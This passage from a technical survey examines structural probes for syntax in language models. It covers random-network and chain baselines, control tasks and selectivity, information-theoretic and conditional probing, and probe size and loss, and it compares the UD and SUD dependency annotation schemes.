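In English, the random layers supply 15.9 of the trained network's 38.6-point gain over the chain, or 41%. On average across the 11 languages, they supply only 5.0 of 28.9 points, or 17%. Results from English alone therefore overstate how well random networks do in general. The trained mBERT beats the stronger of the two baselines in every language, by 15.7 points (Arabic) to 28.1 points (German).

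In Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese, the random layers fall below the chain. Hewitt and Manning had expected any model that encodes word positions to match the chain, and the random network still has its position codes. It also retains word order, since its distance correlation is higher than the chain's in all 11 languages, with an average of 0.65 against 0.55. But its shortest distances are between the wrong pairs of words, because the probe is trained to fit all the distances in a sentence and only a few of them become edges.

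Chi and colleagues describe this network as having "no training", which is not quite accurate. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) count 86 million parameters in mBERT's 12 layers and 92 million in its embeddings, which are large because the vocabulary covers many languages. A version with random layers and trained embeddings therefore keeps more than half of its trained parameters.

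*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) uses three baselines to separate the effect of mBERT's embeddings from that of its layers. The first has random layers on trained embeddings, the second has every parameter random, and the third uses the output of the trained embedding layer, before any of the 12 layers. The probe, from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, predicts directed trees with a label on each edge. The table gives directed scores (UAS).

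| Language | Embedding layer | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random | Trained mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.3 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 63.1 |
| English | 45.6 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 74.2 |
| French | 48.2 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 76.0 |
| German | 49.7 | 46.4 | 39.6 | 84.4 |
| Russian | 46.6 | 42.0 | 36.1 | 75.4 |

For English, an mBERT with entirely random weights gets 37.8% of heads right. Trained embeddings add 4.1 points, and training the layers adds another 32.3. The embeddings add at most 6.8 points in any of the five languages, and in Arabic they lower the score. The paper's text ranks the two random networks in the opposite order on this measure, but its own figures contradict that. If recurrent networks behave similarly, the trained embeddings raised the 2019 baseline of 59.8 somewhat, but most of that score did not depend on them.

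With trained embeddings and random layers, the probe picks the correct edge label, such as "subject", for 66.4% of English words, compared with 65.4% from the embeddings alone. The two scores differ by no more than one point in any of the five languages, so several random layers in a row preserve the information about each word's identity. Making the embeddings random as well lowers the English score only to 58.4%. A random embedding still gives each word its own vector, and the probe learns from the treebank which label that word usually has. The trained mBERT reaches 87.1%.

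For attachment, the probe does worse on the random layers than on the embeddings alone, whereas the random BiLSTM of 2019 more than doubled the UUAS of its embeddings. The difference is probably due to word order. As Acs and colleagues explain, BERT-style models add a position code to each embedding, so the probe can already recover a word's position from the embedding layer's output. Random layers in mBERT can only degrade this information. ELMo's context-free embeddings contain no positions, and the random BiLSTM adds them.

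### What each baseline holds fixed

Two more baselines fall between these. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* combines BERT's position codes with static FastText embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The probe's input therefore encodes each word's identity and position, but each vector contains nothing about the other words in the sentence. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* keeps the trained network but builds the tree directly from the distances between its original vectors, without a probe.

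| Baseline | What it keeps | What a trained network's lead over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | Word order only | The vectors and the probe together add something to adjacency |
| Context-free embeddings | Trained word vectors | Context helps, possibly just by adding word order |
| Static embeddings with position codes | Word vectors and positions | Mixing the words helps |
| Decaying average | Trained word vectors, mixed by a fixed formula | The network mixes words in a more useful way than by nearness |
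| Random layers on trained embeddings | Trained word vectors and the architecture | Training the layers helps |
| Everything random | The architecture | Training the network helps |
| Original vectors without a probe | The whole trained network | The learned linear map helps |

Different objections require different baselines. Comparing the trained network with random layers on trained embeddings tests whether the probe has merely learned how individual words typically behave in syntax, because both networks have the same word vectors. Measuring the total contribution of pretraining requires a comparison with a wholly random network. The chain is the easiest baseline to compute, and it can score higher than a random transformer, as it does in Arabic and Farsi. It also has no parameters, so its score cannot depend on how well a probe was trained.

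Every baseline except the chain and the original vectors needs its own probe, and a researcher who tunes the settings on the trained network may unintentionally handicap the random one.

### From random to trained

Training starts from a random network, so researchers can also track the probe's score during training. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) applies several probes to copies of Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT saved during training. Both models learn from audio recordings without any text. Between 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, most scores hardly changed, and only the structural probe's score rose consistently in every model. Information that links words seems to keep improving after information about single words has settled.

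The same paper cites Orhan and colleagues (2026), who trained a Wav2Vec2 model on 900 hours of speech for up to 400,000 steps. The trees they extracted were about as accurate as those from text-based models.

For text models, related evidence comes from tests of the models' predictions, not their vectors. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that masked language models such as BERT learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of pretraining. Early in training, the predictions resemble those of much simpler models, first ones based only on word frequency and then ones based on which word tends to follow which.

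*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examines attention heads, the components that move information between words. In BERT-style models, some heads abruptly come to focus on a word's neighbours in the parse tree at a consistent point in training, and the models' grammatical abilities also emerge abruptly. Neither of these two works tests whether the structural probe's score rises in the same way. If it does, comparing only the untrained and the final network would miss the sudden rise.

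### Scores for current decoder models

Chen and Chin report the broadest recent figures for decoder models. They trained a probe on every layer of 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using UD's English Web Treebank as the target. At each model's best layer, UUAS was between 0.56 and 0.67 and distance correlation was between 0.65 and 0.76. These UUAS scores, 56 to 67 on the 2019 table's scale, are about the level of the random BiLSTM and far below BERT-large's 82.5.

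The two experiments differ in almost everything that affects the score, so we can't conclude from them that models with up to 27 billion parameters contain less syntax than BERT.

The English Web Treebank differs from the Penn Treebank in its text, which comes from web sources such as blogs, and in its trees, which follow UD instead of Stanford Dependencies. Even the chain, which involves no model, scores 48.9 on the 2019 trees but 41.5 on the English UD trees of Chi and colleagues. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* also had less training data, with 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank after filtering, compared with about 40,000 in the usual Penn Treebank training set.

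The settings also affect the score. *75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) reports a UUAS of 65.5 for mBERT on the English Web Treebank, using the original probe's default settings. Chi and colleagues got 80.1 from mBERT on English UD trees. Both used the same network, so the 15-point gap must come from the set-up, for instance the choice of layer or the treatment of punctuation. The lower figure is within the range of scores for Chen and Chin's decoder models.

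Their probe maps each vector to only 64 numbers, whereas the main 2019 probes used a square matrix. The smaller size probably has little effect on accuracy. Hewitt and Manning found no further gain beyond 64 or 128 dimensions in any of their networks, and Chi and colleagues found the same for mBERT. Nobody in these experiments checked whether this also holds for decoder models, whose vectors can be several times longer.

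Some of the difference may be real, because a word's vector in a decoder model cannot reflect a head that comes later. Arps and colleagues compared decoder models with BERT-style models under one probe. In English, mGPT, a multilingual decoder, scored 58.9 UAS against mBERT's 74.2, and GPT-2 scored 53.1 against 70.9 for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The models also differ in training data and tokenisation, so one-sided context does not explain the whole gap. In Russian, mGPT matched mBERT, which Arps and colleagues attribute to the emphasis on Russian in mGPT's training data. They also note that an earlier study of undirected trees found GPT-2 on a par with BERT-style models. Decoders may therefore be worse mainly at finding the direction of edges, which UUAS ignores.

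Chen and Chin report no scores for a chain or an untrained network, so we cannot tell how much of their scores is due to training. The random mBERT of Chi and colleagues scored 57.4 on English UD trees, within the range of the 13 trained decoders. The set-ups differ, so this does not show that any of the decoders is as poor as a random network, but we cannot rule it out from the scores alone. The lack of these baselines does little harm to Chen and Chin's own argument, which compares distances for the same pair of words across different wh-questions.

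*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* provides better-controlled evidence for decoder models, covering Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B alongside BERT-large. On the English Web Treebank, the probes found edges far more accurately than either a word-order baseline or the original vectors, though they did only about as well as the original vectors on edges whose head was ten steps below the root. The comparison still leaves out random networks, so it shows that the decoders' vectors and the trained probe together beat word order, but not how much pretraining contributed.

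### Layers, and the order in which the tree appears

In most networks, the probe does best in the middle layers. The peak is at layer 7 of 12 for BERT-base, layers 15 and 16 of 24 for BERT-large, and layer 7 or 8 of 12 for mBERT, depending on the language. Arps and colleagues found that mGPT's best layer is 12 of 24. Chen and Chin report that in all 13 of their decoder models, probe performance rises from the embeddings to a plateau in the middle of the network, then declines moderately towards the output.

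This profile is evidence that training matters, because Chi and colleagues found that their random mBERT scored about the same at every layer. Neither the architecture nor the probe produces a peak by itself. The decline near the output is harder to interpret. The last layers have to prepare the prediction of a particular word, and the tree may become less prominent in the vectors or take a form that a linear map cannot extract.

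The best layer also depends on the score used. BERT-large has its highest UUAS at layer 15, but its distance correlation, root accuracy and depth correlation are all higher at layer 16. Reporting only the best layer slightly overstates a model's performance, particularly if the researcher chooses that layer using the same sentences that are used for the final score.

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds parse-tree information to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B through an extra module. A structural probe trained on 3,000 Penn Treebank trees then recovered more edges, mainly in the lower and upper layers. The middle layers may already have contained most of what the probe can extract. Because the treebank, the scheme and the probe stayed the same for every version of each model, the differences in UUAS reflect the models.

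A single score per layer does not show which parts of the tree appear first. Someya and colleagues (2025) divided each tree into two kinds of structure in *Derivational Probing*. The macro-structure is the set of edges between the root verb and its direct dependents. The micro-structures are the phrases below the macro-structure, such as the subject or the object. In "The concert caused a major stir", the macro-structure joins "caused" to "concert" and "stir". The micro-structures join "the" to "concert", and "a" and "major" to "stir".

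They trained and tested on 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. The annotations came from an automatic parser, so the target includes that parser's errors. At each layer, the probe's input was a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below it. The researchers then computed UUAS separately for each kind of structure and summarised its growth as an expected layer:

E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / (S(L) − S(0))

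S(ℓ) is the UUAS at layer ℓ, L is the last layer, and the sum runs from layer 1 to L. The sum weights each layer by its share of the total improvement. Suppose a network has three layers and UUAS rises from 40 at the embeddings to 60, 75 and 80. The gains are 20, 15 and 5, which total 40, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 5) / 40, or about 1.6. If most of the gain had come at layer 3, the expected layer would be closer to 3.

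Someya and colleagues tested four sentence types, and the macro-structure had the highest expected layer for all of them in both BERT-base and BERT-large. They conclude that BERT builds trees from the bottom up, first forming phrases and then linking them to the main verb. Earlier studies found that UUAS declined near the output, but Someya and colleagues saw no decline. They attribute this to the averaging, since the input for a late layer still contains the middle layers.

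Bottom-up construction is one possible explanation, but BERT may instead connect nearby words in earlier layers than distant ones, whatever their place in the tree. Edges inside a phrase are usually short, while a verb and its object often have other words between them. In the example, "major" and "stir" are neighbours, but "caused" and "stir" are three positions apart. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing macro- and micro-edges of equal length.

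In the small and medium versions of GPT-2, by contrast, the expected layers of the two kinds of structure were close together, which Someya and colleagues interpret as the model building both in parallel. They are cautious about this result because their method assumes a model that processes the whole sentence at once. GPT-2 processes words from left to right, so part of the order in which the tree appears follows the order of the words rather than the layers.

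Someya and colleagues also tested whether the timing matters for the model's behaviour, using pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large in 983. The macro-structure tended to form earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's. They suggest that there is an optimal range of layers for linking the subject to the verb. The evidence for such a range is weak, because the models had only 16 and 17 failures and showed opposite patterns.

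## How much of the score could the probe have learned by itself?

A probe learns from its own training trees, which explains part of its score on a random network. The untrained-network baseline measures this by changing the vectors and keeping the annotations. A control task instead keeps the trained network's vectors and replaces the annotations with arbitrary ones. No language model could have learned these from text, so if the probe still scores well, it has probably memorised them.

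### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for problems with one answer per word. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and use it wherever the word occurs. If "the" gets the tag "verb", all three occurrences of "the" in "the dog chased the cat from the room" count as verbs. To learn these tags, a probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise the word's tag. It can then tag new sentences correctly, as long as their words also occurred in its training data.

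A probe could take the same shortcut on the real task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb", whatever role the word plays in the sentence.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe tags 97.2% of words correctly and gets 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity is 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer tags 97.3% correctly but gets 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity is 4.5. The network's extra tenth of a point in tagging accuracy may come from its greater ability to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its tagging accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

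Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that pick each word's head. For the control, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The bilinear probe in the table scores each pair of words with a single learned matrix. Dropout randomly sets some of the probe's inputs to zero during training.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Correct heads | Control task | Selectivity |
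|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Neural, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Neural, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe without dropout, which doesn't match its table.) The neural probe's selectivity of −0.7 means that a probe this flexible can score over 90% on a task with no linguistic content, so a high score is weak evidence about the vectors. It does not mean that the probe memorised the real heads.

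*Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends selectivity as a baseline and treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. That goes too far if "encode" means that the network learned the property from context. The random BiLSTM from the previous section had a selectivity of 20.6 for part-of-speech tagging because its input embeddings contain a lot of information about a word's usual tag.

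The control score also depends on the vectors, although it was meant to isolate the probe. The same linear probe scores 71.2% on the control with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with its second and 75.7% with the random BiLSTM. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to extract from some vectors than from others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem with a probe that prompts the model. This probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control, making it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to the control score.

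*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the vectors are equivalent controls for selecting a probe. I expect both to be useful for comparing networks, because Hewitt and Liang's results combine them informatively. The random BiLSTM almost matches ELMo's second layer in tagging accuracy (96.3% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is 10.8 points lower. In head prediction with the BiLSTM's vectors, the bilinear probe scores 4.3 points lower on real heads than on arbitrary ones.

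### Arbitrary trees

A control for whole trees is harder to define. Suppose the three rules attach "the" and "room" to the last word, "chased" and "from" to the first word, and "dog" and "cat" to themselves. In the example sentence, "dog" and "cat" are then connected to no other word, so the result is not a tree. A probe that picks a head for each word separately can still learn these attachments, but a structural probe always produces a connected tree. White and colleagues leave selectivity out of their study for the related reason that control tasks work on single words, not sentences.

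Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, drew a random tree for each sentence in the English Web Treebank. Nobody can predict a random tree for a new sentence, so they scored the probe on the sentences it had trained on. With BERT-large's vectors, the ordinary structural probe reached a correlation of only 0.24 for distances and 0.21 for depths, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for real trees on new sentences. Even the 0.24 may not be pure memorisation, since the probe can learn facts that hold in every tree. For instance, two words that are each one edge from a third are two edges from each other.

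The probe's roughly one million parameters are therefore not enough to memorise the treebank sentence by sentence. But this control can't detect whether a probe has learned general patterns of English, such as placing an article close to the next noun, because random trees lack these patterns. Hewitt and Liang's control at least lets a probe apply what it has memorised about a word to new sentences. Scores on random networks remain better evidence of how much a probe has learned about the general patterns.

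A control only tests for the shortcut that its designer had in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes Llama and Qwen models on a different kind of task, uses a control that assigns the same random label to all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. The control score therefore measures how well the probe could do using position alone.

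### Does the sentence already contain the tree?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a probe that has learned the task and vectors that encode the structure. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vectors R reduces uncertainty about the annotation T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

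H(T) is the uncertainty about the annotation beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the vectors are known. Their argument has three steps:

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and processing can't add information about the annotation. The vectors therefore contain no more of it than the sentence does.
2. Different sentences almost certainly produce different vectors, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them. The vectors therefore contain no less information than the sentence.
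3. The two amounts must be equal, whatever BERT has learned.

The argument applies to parse trees as well as labels, and to a random network as long as it gives different sentences different vectors. In this sense, the random mBERT contains exactly as much information about the tree as the trained one, so mutual information cannot explain why their probing scores differ by over 20 points.

Pimentel and colleagues also reverse the usual preference for simple probes. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a real probe can only underestimate the information, and a more accurate one underestimates it less. They see no reason to penalise memorisation either, since learning a language involves memorising its words. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table with no learned parameters.

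Pimentel and colleagues trained neural probes on mBERT and on static fastText embeddings, and the results show where the theory stops being useful. A perfect probe could never do worse with mBERT than with fastText, because an mBERT vector determines which word it belongs to. Yet in Turkish, the mBERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while the fastText probe left only 0.23. The mBERT vectors contained the information, but the probe couldn't learn to extract all of it from a limited treebank. For the labels on English dependency edges, mBERT did better, leaving 0.45 bits of uncertainty against fastText's 1.00. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study ease of extraction, but they leave others to define it.

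Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but deny that mutual information is what probing should measure. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but only the original is useful to a reader without the key. They use a measure called V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of functions V can extract:

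I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest uncertainty that any function in the family V can achieve. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, a network can increase the usable information by doing part of the computation, as decryption does. For a structural probe, V consists of squared distances after a linear map, and choosing this family amounts to a hypothesis about how the vectors encode the tree.

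V-information defines ease of extraction, but its value depends on the function family V, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately do not say which family is correct. V-information also does not account for how many examples a probe needs to find the best function.

Conditional probing controls for word identity by comparing two probes. One receives a baseline vector, such as the word's context-free embedding, together with the contextual vector. The other receives the baseline vector together with zeros. The difference between their scores measures what the contextual vector adds. Comparing a probe on the contextual vector alone with a probe on the baseline alone can miss this contribution. If a contextual vector encoded part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, its probe would score lower than the embedding's, even though the vector contains information the embedding lacks.

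For part-of-speech tagging, the simple comparison scores ELMo's first layer at 0.20 bits and its second at 0.16. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the second layer's apparent weakness came from losing information about word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. For dependency labels, the gap between the layers shrinks proportionally less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. These experiments cover labels for words and whole sentences, not the distances that a structural probe predicts.

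### How many dimensions does the probe need?

Making a probe smaller also limits what it can learn. Hewitt and Manning's probes stopped improving once the matrix B had 64 or 128 rows. For BERT-large, a matrix with 64 rows has 65,536 parameters, a sixteenth of the full 1,048,576, so most of the full matrix's capacity adds nothing to the score. Hewitt and Manning couldn't explain why all three models needed roughly the same number of dimensions. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, found the same limit on the English Web Treebank.

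A parse tree needs at most one dimension per edge, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. The result suggests that the syntactic part of the vector space is small, but the probe could still have learned some syntax itself, since 65,536 parameters can encode many general facts about English trees.

Limisiewicz and Mareček redesigned the probe so they could count the dimensions directly. Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect the space and D stretches each axis by its own factor. U doesn't affect distances, so they drop it. Their orthogonal probe rotates the vectors and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In principle, it can produce the same distances as an ordinary probe with a square matrix.

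The change barely affected accuracy on real trees, where the distance correlation went from 0.843 to 0.842. On random trees, the correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.22 for distances and from 0.21 to 0.14 for depths, so the new probe memorises slightly less. Most of the weights went to zero during training, and 189 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions were enough for distances and 137 for depths.

An extra penalty on the weights reduced these numbers much further. With 76 dimensions, the distance correlation was still 0.835, though it fell to 0.746 with 14. Depth needed far fewer dimensions. A single dimension gave a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.858 for the full probe, so one weighted sum of a word's numbers is enough to order the words of a sentence fairly well by depth. The rotation is essential, however. When the researchers trained only the weights, without rotating the vectors first,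 the distance correlation was 0.51.

### The same matrix with a different loss

How much a probe learns depends on its loss as well as its number of parameters. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* used a parser's loss to train the same matrix B, with the last layer of mBERT and at most 12,000 sentences per language. This loss is the total predicted distance along the edges of the annotated tree minus the total along the edges of the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees are the same.

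As we saw, the parser found more edges in seven of nine languages, while the structural probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. The example "She ate green apples" shows how this can happen. Suppose the parser predicts these distances:

| Pair | Tree distance | Parser's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| she, ate | 1 | 1.0 |
| ate, apples | 1 | 1.0 |
| green, apples | 1 | 1.0 |
| she, apples | 2 | 2.1 |
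| ate, green | 2 | 2.1 |
| she, green | 3 | 1.9 |

The spanning tree is correct, so UUAS is 100% and the parser's loss is zero. Further training therefore wouldn't correct the last distance, which puts "green" closer to "she" than "apples" is and lowers the rank correlation for "she" to 0.5. The parser only has to separate near pairs from far ones. The structural probe's loss also penalises errors among the far pairs, and reducing those errors can make the probe get an edge wrong.

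When the researchers instead measured distances in the predicted trees, the parser's correlation was higher by 0.0006 on average. The structural probe's advantage therefore came from its raw distances, not from better trees. The correlation is the better score for testing Hewitt and Manning's strict claim about every pair of words, while UUAS is better for testing whether a simple probe can recover the edges.

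The parser had a higher UUAS than the probe with no extra parameters. The comparison covers only the trained mBERT, so it doesn't show whether the parser's loss would also raise the score of a random network.

White and colleagues changed the distance function and kept the number of parameters the same. Their most successful version uses a radial basis function (RBF), which turns the linear probe's squared distance d² into

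2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. The new distance grows with the old one but never exceeds 2. The table compares the two probes on mBERT.

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Distance Spearman, linear | Distance Spearman, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
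| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They point out that self-attention, like the RBF, takes the exponential of a comparison of two linearly mapped vectors.

The formula undermines this conclusion. The RBF distance always rises when the linear distance rises, so for any given B the two rank all pairs of words in the same order. They therefore produce the same spanning tree and the same rank correlations. A linear probe could produce every tree that the RBF probe finds, so the improvement must come from training finding a better B. The RBF is almost flat at large distances, so training concentrates on nearby words, much as it does with the parser's loss.

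The other two functions that White and colleagues tried can change the order of the distances, but neither helped consistently. The polynomial probe had a higher UUAS than the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid probe had a lower UUAS than the linear probe in all six languages.

Pal and Pawar could not reproduce these probes and designed their own. On the last layer of BERT, their RBF probe reached a UUAS of 69.7, compared with 66.7 for a linear probe. On BERT-large, the scores were 60.8 and 60.1. Their printed formula reduces each word to a single number, so it is unclear what the probe computed.

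### Adding labels and direction

Two further designs recover parts of the tree that distances leave out. DepProbe, by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, predicts a root and points all edges away from it. Its second matrix picks the root and also predicts which of 37 labels belongs on the edge between each word and its head.

DepProbe predicts labels as well as heads, so it can be scored by labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of words with both the correct head and the correct label. Averaged over 13 treebanks, DepProbe on mBERT reached a LAS of 60 and an unlabelled attachment score (UAS), which counts only heads, of 67. A full parser reached a LAS of 88 and a UAS of 91, but training it adjusts 183 million parameters, including mBERT's own, whereas DepProbe has 127,000. The combined distance and depth probes of Kulmizev and colleagues have 197,000 parameters and predict no labels.

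DepProbe was also useful for choosing which language's treebank to train a parser on when the parser would be used on another language. Its LAS identified the better of two treebanks an estimated 94% of the time, without the need to train a full parser on each.

The Polar Probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), uses one matrix for both distances and directions. Squared distances between mapped vectors still encode the tree, but the direction from one vector to another now encodes the edge's label and which of the two words is the head. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* describes the additional loss, which compares pairs of edges and is lower when edges with the same label point in the same direction and edges with different labels point in different directions.

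The Polar Probe matched the structural probe's UUAS and distinguished labels much better. Its area under the curve (AUC), where 50% is chance, was 95%, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 80% for the model's original vectors. The structural probe's map apparently discards some label information, which its loss does not require it to keep.

On a randomly initialised language model, the Polar Probe scored 50%, no better than chance. A classifier like DepProbe's can learn each word's usual label separately, but the Polar Probe needs one direction that fits every subject, whatever the noun and verb. Memorising words helps much less with that, though the 50% score might also mean that training failed on the random vectors.

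## How do annotation schemes differ in the trees they give a sentence?

The baselines and control tasks described so far vary the network, the probe or the labels, but not the grammar behind the annotated trees. Two annotation schemes can give the same sentence quite different trees, so the choice of scheme affects both a probe's score and the baseline it has to beat.

### Where the schemes come from

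Stanford Dependencies (SD), the target of the 2019 experiment, began as the output of a parser. The first versions of the Stanford parser produced phrase-structure trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases, and a set of rules turned these into dependencies. Hewitt and Manning chose SD, reasoning that capturing most of it implies an understanding of English syntax.

*Function Words in Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Nivre and Zeman, 2024) explains that UD's designers took their grammatical relations from Stanford Dependencies (SD), their word classes from a Google tag set and their morphological features from a system called Interset, and revised all three heavily. They made content words the heads because content words differ less between languages than function words do.

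UD's designers follow Tesnière, who treated a pair such as "has slept" as a single unit, a nucleus, spread over two words. They therefore do not claim that "slept" governs "has" in the way that it governs its subject. A tree still needs a head for every word, so UD makes the content word the head and gives the edge a special label, such as "aux" for auxiliaries or "case" for prepositions. De Marneffe and colleagues stress that UD trees have to be read together with these labels. A structural probe ignores the labels, so it does not distinguish the edge between "has" and "slept" from the edge between a subject and its verb.

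Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018) proposed Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*. They objected that UD flattens the hierarchy among function words and that reducing the differences between languages makes a treebank less useful for studying those differences. In *Starting a new treebank?* (2021), they give word order as an example. Languages that put the verb before its object tend to have prepositions, while languages that put the object first tend to have postpositions. A preposition therefore behaves towards its noun much as a verb does towards its object, but UD makes the verb the head of its object and the noun the head of its preposition. SUD makes both the verb and the preposition heads. Gerdes and colleagues call SUD an alternative to UD, not a competitor, and accept that UD may be the better starting point for studying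 meaning.

### The decisions

SUD's main test for the head of a phrase is which word determines where the phrase can occur. "To Mary" can't replace "Mary" in "Mary slept", and "Mary" can't replace "to Mary" in "the boy talked to Mary". Because the two fit different positions, "Mary" can't be the head of "to Mary", so the head is "to". By the same test, "has" is the head of "has chosen", because "chosen" can't replace "has chosen".

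| Construction | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary: "has slept" | "has" depends on "slept" | "slept" depends on "has" |
| Copula: "am happy" | "am" depends on "happy" | "happy" depends on "am" |
| Preposition: "in Paris" | "in" depends on "Paris" | "Paris" depends on "in" |
| Subordinating conjunction: "that she left" | "that" depends on "left" | "left" depends on "that" |
| Determiner: "the house" | "the" depends on "house" | "the" depends on "house" |
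| Coordination: "Ann, Bob and Carl" | "Bob" and "Carl" depend on "Ann" | "Bob" depends on "Ann", "Carl" on "Bob" |

Annotation schemes can differ in the root they give a sentence with a copula. SUD's home page has the example "I'm happy about this", whose root is the verb "am". In UD, the root is "happy", because UD treats copulas as auxiliaries even when the predicate is an adjective or a noun.

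The schemes also differ when a verb has several auxiliaries. In "I would have left", SUD makes "have" depend on "would" and "left" on "have". UD makes both auxiliaries depend on "left", so its tree does not show which auxiliary governs the other.

For relative pronouns such as "which", SUD makes an exception to its test for heads. "It is perfect" and "which is perfect" occur in different positions, since only the second can modify a noun, so the test would favour "which" as the head. But "which" is also the subject of its clause, and it can have only one place in the tree. In *Improving Surface-syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD)*, Gerdes and colleagues leave the pronoun inside the clause and call this decision pragmatic rather than theoretical.

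The arguments are more evenly balanced for determiners. "Boy" and "the boy" occur in different positions, which supports making "the" the head, as some theories of grammar do (the "DP hypothesis"). But "this morning" can modify a verb and "this boy" can't, so the noun also helps determine where the phrase can occur. SUD keeps UD's analysis, in which the noun is the head, so comparing the two can't show whether a model's vectors fit the DP hypothesis.

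In coordination, UD and SUD both treat the first conjunct as the head and attach "and" to the conjunct after it. They differ from the third conjunct onwards. UD attaches every later conjunct to the first, which the Universal Dependencies guidelines call a "technical head". SUD attaches each conjunct to the one before it, mainly because this keeps dependencies short. UD has the small advantage that it can distinguish two readings of "A and B or C". C depends on A in "(A and B) or C" and on B in "A and (B or C)", whereas SUD attaches C to B in both.

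When conjuncts share a modifier, SUD also attaches it to the nearest conjunct. In "good food and coffee with a nice atmosphere", the phrase "with a nice atmosphere" depends on "coffee" in SUD and on "food" in UD.

UD's treatment of prepositions is more unusual in the history of dependency grammar than its treatment of auxiliaries. Osborne and Maxwell, in *A Historical Overview of the Status of Function Words in Dependency Grammar*, found that dependency grammarians almost unanimously made prepositions heads but varied more on auxiliaries. For example, *The Status of Function Words in Dependency Grammar* (2024) notes that Matthews (1981) made auxiliaries dependents, whereas many grammarians at the time made them heads. Osborne (2015) argues in *Diagnostics for Constituents* that the standard textbook tests for whether words form a phrase also support making most function words heads. However,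 the choice most grammarians made is not evidence about a language model's vectors.

### Converting one scheme into the other

A fair comparison needs UD and SUD trees for the same sentences, and researchers usually convert the UD trees to SUD automatically. The conversion reverses the edges for auxiliaries, copulas, prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, moves some other dependents, and rearranges coordination.

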